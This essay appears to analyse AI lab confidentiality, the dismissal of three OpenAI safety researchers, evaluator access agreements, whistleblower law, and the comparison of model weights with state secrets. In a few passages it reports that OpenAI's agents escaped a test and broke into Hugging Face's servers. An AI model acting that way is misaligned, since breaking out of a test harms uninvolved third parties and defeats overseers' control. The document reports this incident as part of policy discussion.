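OpenAI had good reason to investigate, because someone had told a reporter about a valuable design and some of these employees had discussed related matters with an outsider in messages that no longer existed. But the missing messages are weak evidence of guilt. Korbak says that disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and someone guarding a secret would use them for the same reason as someone leaking it. A company has better grounds to object to staff using a personal app for company business, because it can't later check what they disclosed.

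The researchers have been more specific than OpenAI, which could easily disprove their accounts if it had documents that contradicted them. This makes their accounts more credible, though people accused of leaking have an obvious interest in denying it. Employers have legal and ethical reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, as Mowshowitz accepts in his account of the firings. Privacy doesn't explain why OpenAI would withhold those details from the employees themselves, although fear of a lawsuit might. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni publicly invited the company to write to the three with any specific concerns and predicted that it would not.

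Nobody has publicly identified The Information's source. All three researchers deny leaking anything to anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to the press. OpenAI has not said which rule each of them broke, what the further breach of trust was, or whether the inquiry traced the leaked story to them. The researchers believe their criticism of the company influenced the decision, but it is unclear whether it did.

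The dismissals could discourage other employees whatever OpenAI's real reasons were, because staff can't avoid a mistake that nobody has described. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three said in their letter that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They also said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives and followed "the working norms of the time". Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in 2024. Unwritten norms give employees little protection when managers change their minds about what is allowed.

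Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on October 29. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. The letter set a deadline of November 13, but individual members of Congress can't force a company to answer. The letter called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers", which assumes part of what is in dispute.

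### What outside evaluators may see

Employees can discuss a technical danger with an outside evaluator who is able to judge it and has promised to keep secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with such groups for years, usually on the companies' terms. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. In September both companies promised to let evaluators work inside their offices.

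| Arrangement in 2026 | What the evaluator sees | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol | The model and its full chain of thought | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a narrow review of chemical and biological weapons risks | Anthropic must approve the findings |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, with three exclusions | METR, but Anthropic can require certain redactions |
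| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and talks with researchers | Apollo, but OpenAI can request redactions and limits the use of staff conversations |

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on the risk of models acting against human intentions. The agreement excludes customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures.

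Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Readers would at least learn of any disagreement METR made public, which wasn't possible when the company had to approve the whole text.

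Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, so it excluded model architectures from the information it gives six independent evaluators from METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company generally intends to share architectures, after internal approval, when the matter is important enough. Anthropic also requires the six to work separately from the rest of METR, so even colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see what they learn.

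The worry about leaks has some basis, because every organisation that receives a secret becomes another place to steal it from. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models in March and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data in May, though neither incident did much harm.

An architecture can also be the source of a danger. Astra's recurrent depth is an example, because evaluators who are not told how a model reasons will find it harder to judge whether its chain of thought can be trusted. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a person familiar with the negotiations called this overlap a key sticking point. Anthropic's terms let the company decide when an architecture matters enough to share, although METR has promised to describe the limits on its access.

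OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators can see some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

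OpenAI's terms also restrict how Apollo can use an employee's warning. Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The restriction guards against rumours and mistakes, but it may also keep the public from hearing about a problem that an employee describes if there is no written record of it.

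### How written rules could separate sharing from leaking

Evaluators' agreements are between the evaluator and the company, so they may not cover what an engineer can say when someone from METR asks a question. The fired researchers urged OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. There is no industry standard to copy. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found no common framework even for describing how much access evaluators have, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report.

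Under its confidentiality policy, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted to a single project team, and begins the names of documents and chat channels with the level. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. The policy gives examples of acceptable and unacceptable remarks. New employees practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses so staff can learn from them.

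A developer's rules for its own staff would need to cover at least which outsiders an employee may talk to, about what, through which channels, and who can approve an exception. Anthropic's terms for METR already cover part of this in an unusual way. An ordinary confidentiality agreement forbids staff from disclosing anything the company has not approved, whereas Anthropic lets staff tell the METR team anything outside a short list of exclusions, which they can check before speaking.

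Rules like these would have made the OpenAI cases much easier to judge. If OpenAI had told its staff in writing to contact METR only through Slack, Korbak would clearly have broken the rule by using Signal, though perhaps only in a minor way. If it had allowed other secure apps, the same messages would have been part of his job. Greenblatt was an outside campaigner when he drafted his proposal and a METR contractor when he read the logs, so permission to discuss the Hugging Face attack with him didn't automatically extend to Astra's design. OpenAI could have avoided this ambiguity with a written permission that named both the person and the topic.

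Balesni's case would have depended on the document. Permission to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal does not necessarily include permission to send him a draft, and two careful people can disagree about whether a draft still contains a secret. A company could require a second person to check the document before it is sent outside, much as a government reviews a manuscript. The reviewer would need a short deadline and a duty to give reasons, or the company could block an inconvenient warning by delaying the review.

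## What protects an AI employee who reports a danger?

A company can set rules on which outsiders its employees may talk to, but it can also change those rules, so an employee who reports a danger against the company's wishes needs legal protection from retaliation. No US federal statute provides this specifically for AI staff. California, New York and the European Union protect some reports to officials. None of the three clearly protects reports to outside evaluators, and only the EU protects some reports to journalists.

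### Dangers that break no law

The demand for special protection goes back to "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a June 2024 open letter by 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" (quoted in Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). They also thought ordinary whistleblower law offered little help, because it protects people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were legal.

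The letter addressed companies, not legislators. It asked them not to punish staff who go public as a last resort, to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to support open criticism. It also asked for an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

The signatories were broadly right about the law. Federal protection for private employees comes from many separate statutes, each written for one industry or one kind of wrongdoing. In *The Future of AI Regulation*, an article for the National Whistleblower Center, Smulison points out that nuclear and aviation workers have clear protection that AI workers lack. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law, but it applies only to government employees. Sayidali and colleagues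 think it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned an official in advance that the company's agents might break out of a test and into Hugging Face's servers.

One partial exception is a 2013 statute that protects employees of federal contractors who tell certain officials, members of Congress or their own managers about a substantial and specific danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cite it as a model for future AI legislation, but it may already protect staff at developers that sell to the government. A court would have to decide whether the danger must relate to the contract. In 2026 the Senate passed a bill to strengthen contractors' protections, according to remarks by Senator Chuck Grassley on Capitol Releases (2026).

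### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53, for example by making a false statement about catastrophic risk, or that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk.

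A risk counts as "catastrophic" only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and only if it arises in one of a few ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An employee who thinks a chatbot is pushing a handful of vulnerable users towards suicide is describing something terrible, but probably not a catastrophic risk.

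The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. It is unclear whether one member of Congress counts as a "federal authority". Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue, ask for a quick order to stop the retaliation, and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

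The main weakness of these rights is that they exclude most of a developer's staff. They cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Earlier versions of the bill also included contractors and unpaid advisers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

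California's SB 53 protects safety team members who report a catastrophic danger, even if no law has been broken. Other staff have some protection under the state's general whistleblower law, which covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to an official. An ordinary engineer who tells the attorney general that the company lied about its safety practices can rely on that law. But if the same engineer finds a catastrophic danger and no violation, SB 53 does not protect them for reporting it, even though people outside the safety team may be the first to notice a problem.

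New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes safety duties on leading developers but has no whistleblower terms. The state's general labour law provides much of the missing protection. Sayidali and colleagues identify New York as the exception among states, most of which protect only reports of violations. Since 2022, section 740 of its Labor Law has also protected reports to a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger is not catastrophic. The section covers former employees and many independent contractors.

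An employee must usually try to tell the employer before going to a public body, unless the danger is imminent and serious or the employee reasonably expects the company to destroy evidence. A successful claimant can get the job back, lost pay and sometimes punitive damages. On paper this protects employees better than SB 53 does, but it is of little use to someone who works in San Francisco.

### What changed in the European Union in August 2026

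The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in the fields it lists. It has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, since August 2, 2026. Member states implement the directive through their own laws, so penalties and compensation vary.

The EU Whistleblower Directive covers far more people than the American laws do. Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, trainees, shareholders and job applicants can all qualify if they learned of the breach through work. Colleagues who help them can qualify too. Whistleblowers must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. They can report within the company or go straight to a national authority or an EU body. The European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous channel for such reports since November 2025.

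The directive still requires a breach, a limit similar to the one criticized in the Right to Warn letter, but it defines a breach to include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically violating it. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer that knows about a grave danger and does nothing is therefore probably breaking the law in Europe, but might not be in the United States.

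An employee can also go public if they reported to an authority and saw no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They can also do so if they reasonably believe the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage, or if reporting to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

Under EU law, an employer that punishes someone for any reason after they report a danger must prove that the report was not the reason. Nobody can sign these rights away. But most staff of the leading developers work outside the EU. An engineer in California can send a report to the AI Office, but if the company then fires the engineer, a California court would probably apply American law to the firing.

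### When confidentiality agreements give way

An employee who keeps the right to report may still fear a lawsuit for disclosing secrets. Since 2016, US law has given people immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The employee may also use the secret in a sealed court filing. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or they cannot recover extra damages and legal fees from that employee.

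Because the immunity covers disclosures made "solely" to report wrongdoing, an employee who claims it may not be able to get a lawsuit dismissed early. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued a manager who had carried boxes of documents out of the office and given them to his lawyer. He claimed immunity, but the judge refused to dismiss the case because nobody had yet established what was in the documents or whether he meant to use them only to report wrongdoing. The immunity also doesn't excuse accessing files without permission. An employee is much safer taking one relevant evaluation they were already entitled to read than downloading a whole folder.

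A second protection comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from telling the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form warning witnesses in internal investigations that it could discipline them for discussing the matter without approval. The SEC acted even though it knew of nobody the form had silenced. Gitau and colleagues value the rule for this reason, since an agreement can frighten people into silence even if no court would enforce it.

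In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke its rule against impeding whistleblowers, and Senator Grassley wrote to Sam Altman about the agreements, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The rule applies to private companies too, but it protects only communications about securities violations. A report to the SEC about a dangerous model would qualify if the company had misled investors about that model.

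The EU Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 has a broader exception than the American immunity. A court must reject a company's claim if the person disclosed the secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest. The exception doesn't list permitted recipients, so it can cover disclosures to a journalist, and the misconduct need not be illegal. It defeats a trade secret claim but doesn't by itself stop the company from firing the employee.

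### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, clause by clause

Senator Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would protect employees who report two kinds of problem.

One kind of protected disclosure concerns an "AI security vulnerability", meaning any lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. An employee who told Congress that half the company could copy the model weights would qualify for protection. This clause is unusual because the disclosures it protects should help the company keep its secrets.

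The other is an "AI violation", which covers any breach of federal law connected with AI, and also "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. As Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, employees would not have to prove that anyone broke the law. They would need a reasonable belief, which is slightly stricter than the good faith Luskin describes, because a sincere belief can be unreasonable.

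Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, want to delete the words about failing to respond. They argue that an employee would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. They somewhat overstate the first problem, since the employee needs only to reasonably believe both. But the wording could hurt someone who goes to an official on the day they discover a danger, before the company has had time to respond. The wording also has no settled meaning, so courts would have to decide what it covers.

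The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors in any role, so it avoids SB 53's main weakness. It does not clearly cover an outside evaluator's staff who want to report a developer, because the ban on retaliation applies to an employer that pays the person for work, and the developer usually doesn't pay the evaluator's researchers. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

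Employees could report to a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or a congressional committee. They could also tell a supervisor or someone else working for the employer who they reasonably believe can investigate or fix the problem. Helping an official investigation would also be protected.

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue and ask for a jury. An employee who won would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and damages that include legal costs. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year deadline, but that applies to the lawsuit. The complaint to the department would follow the procedure for airline whistleblowers, which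 allows only 90 days. An employee who relied on the six-year deadline could miss the earlier one and lose the right to sue.

Back pay may not cover what AI staff stand to lose. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, roughly half of it in equity. Courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested shares. Someone on a work visa could also have to leave the country long before winning a case.

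The last clause prevents employers from using contracts to waive these rights or to force disputes into arbitration. Gitau and colleagues read it as stopping a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who has made a protected report. They also want to add a ban on discouraging reports, modelled on the SEC's rule.

Protection is less certain when a report reveals trade secrets. The bill protects only a "lawful act", and the 2016 trade-secret immunity covers only reports of suspected violations of law. If an employee gives a regulator a secret document about a danger that breaks no law, the company could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and therefore unprotected. A judge might well reject that argument, because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to everything the bill lets people report.

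### Where the federal proposals stand

The bill went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee, and 22 advocacy groups wrote to its chairman in support. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons introduced nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the standalone bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on November 5.

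In wider negotiations at the same time, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had not agreed on an AI safety bill, and no committee would act before the election, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Klobuchar is also one of Grassley's co-sponsors. Democrats then won both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Any bill not passed by early January 2027 lapses with the old Congress, but a proposal with sponsors from both parties has a fair chance of being reintroduced.

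In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican who also sponsors the House version of Grassley's bill, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a competing discussion draft. The U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) copies most of Grassley's procedure and remedies but changes what people may report. It limits an "AI violation" to a breach of federal law and drops the clause on security vulnerabilities. It also adds any disclosure protected under the rules for federal employees, which include reports of a substantial and specific danger. If courts applied those rules to private staff, the draft would protect warnings about lawful dangers, however the company responded. If they limited the rules to government workers, it would not protect employees in the cases that prompted the Right to Warn letter.

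The draft would also suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. New York's general labour law would still apply, but SB 53's protections might not. A safety employee in California could then lose a narrow but clear right to report catastrophic dangers and gain a broader federal one that depends on a cross-reference.

Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23. Saxena describes duties to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside audits, but doesn't mention whistleblowers. Leaving them out of the act would be a mistake, because an auditor often needs an insider to explain what to look for. As of mid-September, none of the 11 bills had reached the House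 floor.

### One evaluation, three recipients

The employee from the press disclosure and the report has an internal evaluation showing that a model has a dangerous ability the company has not disclosed. The table shows how each law or proposal would treat the employee, depending on who receives the evaluation.

| Law or proposal | Official | Outside evaluator | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Protected if the employee works on safety risks and the danger is catastrophic, or the company broke SB 53 | Not protected | Not protected |
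| New York Labor Law | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific, usually after telling the employer | Not protected | Not protected |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Protected if the employee reasonably believes the company is breaching the AI Act | Protected only if the conditions for going public apply | Protected if official channels fail, are likely to fail, or the danger is urgent |
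| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Protected if the company broke federal law or responded badly to the danger | Doubtful | Not protected |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Protected if the company broke federal law; otherwise uncertain | Doubtful | Not protected |

A government official is the safest person to report to under all of these protections. But the official may not understand an evaluation of the model, and no American agency has a general duty to act on a dangerous model that breaks no law. If the evaluation contains classified information, the employee must use the separate channels for reporting it.

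An evaluator is more likely to understand the document, yet none of the laws names evaluators as recipients, although the Right to Warn letter proposed an independent organisation as one. Under the two federal proposals, an employee might argue that an evaluator hired to investigate an incident is someone "working for the employer" with authority to investigate. That argument would fit a case like Tomek Korbak's contacts with METR better than a conversation with an evaluator who had no role at the company. The Great American draft would require large developers to give licensed auditors access to their personnel, and would require the auditors to alert the attorney general within seven days if a breach of the audit rules posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Adding those auditors to the protected recipients would make sense. Legislators have better reason to leave out evaluators in general,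 because anyone can call themselves an evaluator and many also work for competitors.

None of these laws would protect an American employee who went to a journalist. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure if official channels had failed or were futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious, but never for classified information. They call this protection unprecedented in the United States, which is true for most private employees but not for government employees. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that the government was cancelling marshals' overnight missions during a hijacking alert, and was fired for disclosing sensitive security information. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for him, holding that whistleblower law could protect his disclosure because no statute specifically prohibited it.

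Companies would object that a journalist can't easily tell which details of an evaluation would help an attacker. This is a good reason to require employees to disclose only what is necessary for the warning, but a weaker reason to refuse them all protection. In Europe, an employee who doesn't meet the conditions of the EU Whistleblower Directive might still rely on the European Court of Human Rights' test in *Halet*, though possibly only after years of litigation.

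## How far does the comparison with state secrets hold?

The comparison with state secrets is strongest for model weights and weakest for evaluation results. A foreign state that obtains a model's weights can run the model, and nobody can take the file back. Leaking an evaluation result mostly informs people about a risk, and the company hiding the result does not answer to voters and may be protecting its sales. Governments could therefore justify severe penalties for selling weights without treating everything an AI developer knows as a state secret.

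### Why weights resemble a weapon

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who wanted AI staff to hold clearances, makes the most forceful case for the comparison. In *Lock down the labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that stealing the weights of a sufficiently powerful model would be like Nazi Germany getting a duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos, because the thief gets the product of years of work by copying one file. The 2024 RAND report on securing weights is less dramatic but also warns that a thief would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" the model.

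In one respect, stolen model weights are more dangerous than the hydrogen bomb article in the *Progressive* case. Judge Warren accepted that a reader of the article would still need a large industry to build a bomb. A state that steals weights needs only the computing power to run them, which it may already have.

Foreign intelligence services are also much more capable than the thieves a company normally faces. Aschenbrenner cites a security expert's estimate that even after a private crash programme in security, China could probably steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) cites a Gladstone AI report describing attacks that cost less than $20,000 and could paralyse a data centre. States also recruit insiders. Linwei Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme and wrote that he would help China build computing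 infrastructure "on par with the international level", according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

Competition gives companies a reason to protect their models less than the public would want. Aschenbrenner points out that a company that accepts 10% slower research in return for better security may fall behind its rivals, even if the country would benefit from every company accepting the delay. This is a good argument for government involvement. A company judges the seriousness of a theft by its own losses, but other people may suffer most of the harm.

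He also draws on nuclear history. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite would work in a reactor, and his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. German scientists then measured graphite incorrectly, had no published figure to check against, and turned to heavy water, which held them back. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, because German officials also worried about the cost of pure graphite. But the example shows that a single technical finding can be worth keeping secret, even when it is far from a finished weapon.

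Later proposals build on the same reasoning. IFP, an American think tank, proposed a national effort to reach the highest of RAND's five security levels. Aschenbrenner thinks only a government can provide that level of security, because it can vet staff thoroughly and threaten leakers with prison.

Some of his own evidence weakens the case. Trading firms such as Jane Street protect secrets that an employee could reveal in an hour's conversation without using security clearances, although they have less to fear from foreign spies. He also conceded in 2024 that stealing GPT-4's weights would not help China much. A theft matters more the further the stolen model is ahead of those anyone can download. According to CBS News, Moonshot says that its open-weight model Kimi K3 trails the best American models but beats some closed ones at certain tasks. If free models are only months behind, keeping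 weights secret delays access to similar capabilities by only months, though that time could be valuable if defenders use it to fix weaknesses.

### Why a company is not a government

A government's power to keep secrets comes, at least in theory, from citizens who accept some secrecy in return for protection and can vote out officials who abuse it. Citizens have not given an AI company's board that authority, and the company has a commercial interest in what the public hears. The Right to Warn letter, quoted by Axios, said that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". When a company hides a dangerous test result, it may be protecting the public from attackers and itself from losing customers, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more.

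The people at risk often have no relationship with the company. OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in an OpenAI test. In a September letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing The New York Times, said the company had dictated the terms of the outside audit and given the auditors data on only one week of the operation. OpenAI had legitimate secrets to protect, including customers' data and its model designs, but a company whose system has harmed someone else is a poor judge of how much investigators need to see.

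Advocates of whistleblowing think employees can correct this imbalance. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2018) argues that intellectual property law often keeps crucial information about AI systems hidden, and that insiders can reveal wrongdoing that outsiders can't detect. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites it for the claim that whistleblowers bring 40% of fraud to light in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. These figures offer some support, but an employee who finds false invoices usually knows they are false, whereas competent researchers can disagree about whether a test result shows that a model is seriously dangerous.

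Supporters of open weights dispute another part of the comparison, the assumption that releasing a capable model does more harm than good. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a joint letter that open models help people find and fix vulnerabilities and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. For example, CBS News reported that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged its work as an attack and blocked it, so it used open-weight models instead.

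Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The letter also defends only a developer's choice to publish its own weights. The developer can test the model first and decide to withhold it if it is dangerous. An employee who leaks the weights makes that decision for everyone else, possibly without knowing the test results.

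### Who can judge a secret?

In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), the political scientist Rahul Sagar explains why democracies struggle to control official secrets. Citizens can't weigh the harm of disclosing a secret without learning the secret, so they leave the decision to officials. Sagar compares this to "asking the suspect to provide the evidence". The same problem arises when an AI company decides whether employees may reveal its own failures.

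Sagar doubts that the other branches of government can solve it. Posner, in his review of Sagar's work, notes that Sagar approves of judges deferring to the executive, because they lack the training to second-guess soldiers and spies. Sagar would also keep leaking illegal, since no single official can know which disclosures will serve the public, according to a review quoted in Memex's *When are leaks legitimate?*. But he thinks that breaking the law can be morally justified. Aftergood (2014), in a review of Sagar's book *Secrets and Leaks*, lists his conditions:

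- the leak reveals an abuse of public authority;
- it rests on clear and convincing evidence;
- it does not threaten public safety disproportionately;
- the leaker limits its scope and scale as far as possible;
- the leaker acts openly, although Sagar allows anonymity for exposing gross wrongdoing.

An employee who gives a journalist a dangerous test result could meet most of these conditions by removing the details an attacker would need. This would be hard for an employee who posts model weights, because the file is useful only if it is complete, and the leaker can't limit who uses it or for what. Even the disclosure to the journalist fits the first condition badly, because a company that hides a lawful danger isn't abusing public authority. It seems reasonable to extend the condition to private companies whose products endanger outsiders, but that goes further than Sagar's argument, which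 concerns powers that citizens have given to a government.

Aftergood thinks Sagar gives up too easily on official review. From 1996 to 2012, the panel that hears appeals against classification decisions completely overturned the agency's decision in 27% of cases and partly overturned it in another 41%. This shows that officials will correct each other when reviewing decisions is their job, though it doesn't mean that two-thirds of all secrets are improper, since people probably appeal the weakest decisions. An employee of an AI company who thinks it has wrongly made a finding confidential can usually appeal only to the company.

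Sagar also discusses a rule from the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson. Under their rule, a government may hide the details of a policy, but it must disclose the policy itself and admit that it is withholding details. Sagar objects that admitting a secret exists, or giving reasons for it, can sometimes defeat its purpose. This problem is serious for a covert operation but usually smaller for an AI model. A company can announce that its model can break into certain networks, and that the company is withholding the method, without helping attackers much. Gutmann and Thompson's rule may therefore suit AI developers better than the intelligence agencies they had in mind.

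### Decisions, promises and oversight

The rules that limit what US officials may classify do not bind managers at an AI developer, who can make almost anything confidential. If a government punished breaches of a company's confidentiality rules as it punishes leaks of state secrets, it would be letting private managers decide which disclosures were serious crimes.

AI companies' staff and intelligence contractors' staff make more similar promises than critics of the comparison suggest. Both promise secrecy in a written agreement. AI staff take no public oath, but contractors' staff with clearances generally don't take the civil servant's oath of office either, and that oath is a promise to support the Constitution, not to keep secrets. The contractor's agreement, however, contains a warning that a leak may be a crime, while an AI engineer who signs a company's standard form is likely to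 think mainly of dismissal or a lawsuit. Before a government imposes criminal penalties on that engineer, it should at least say clearly which files the penalties cover.

Holders of state secrets answer to inspectors general, congressional committees and courts, though this oversight often fails. AI developers answer mainly to their directors and investors, although outside checks are growing. Illinois has passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of leading AI models, according to Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026).

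Federal oversight has been less orderly. In June 2026 the administration set up voluntary testing, imposed and then withdrew export controls on Anthropic, and asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Constantin reports that the House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI about the fired researchers also asked it to keep a pause on its models until independent oversight existed. They had to ask because no agency had a settled duty to provide that oversight.

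An AI employee can have worse legal options for raising a concern than an intelligence officer. An officer with an urgent concern has a legal route to Congress, although it took more than eight months in the Gabbard case. An AI engineer outside the safety team may have no protected way to report a danger that breaks no law. New York is one exception. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* identifies Illinois as another, because Illinois law protects any employee who in good faith reports a substantial and specific danger. However, most of the engineers who would need this protection work in California.

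### Harm and reversibility

The harm from a leak, and the chance of undoing it, depend on the kind of information.

| What leaks | Likely harm | Can anyone undo it? | Would a description warn the public just as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Recipients can run the model without the developer's safeguards | No, but the advantage shrinks as free models improve | Nearly always |
| Architectures and training methods | A capable rival saves time and computing power | No, but the rival might have found the method anyway | Usually, unless the design itself causes the danger |
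| Evaluation materials | Developers can train on the answers; hazardous details can help a misuser | Testers can write new questions but can't recall a recipe | Usually, unless the test itself is flawed |
| Evaluation results | Lost sales and sometimes a clue for attackers | No, but fixing the weakness removes much of the harm | The result is the warning |

Designs are the difficult middle case. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting methods and design knowledge (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites evidence that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, leaking a method that halves the necessary computing power would give a rival roughly eight months of average progress. This could matter a great deal to a state, but if the rival would have discovered the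 method itself a year later, the benefit of the leak lasts only until then.

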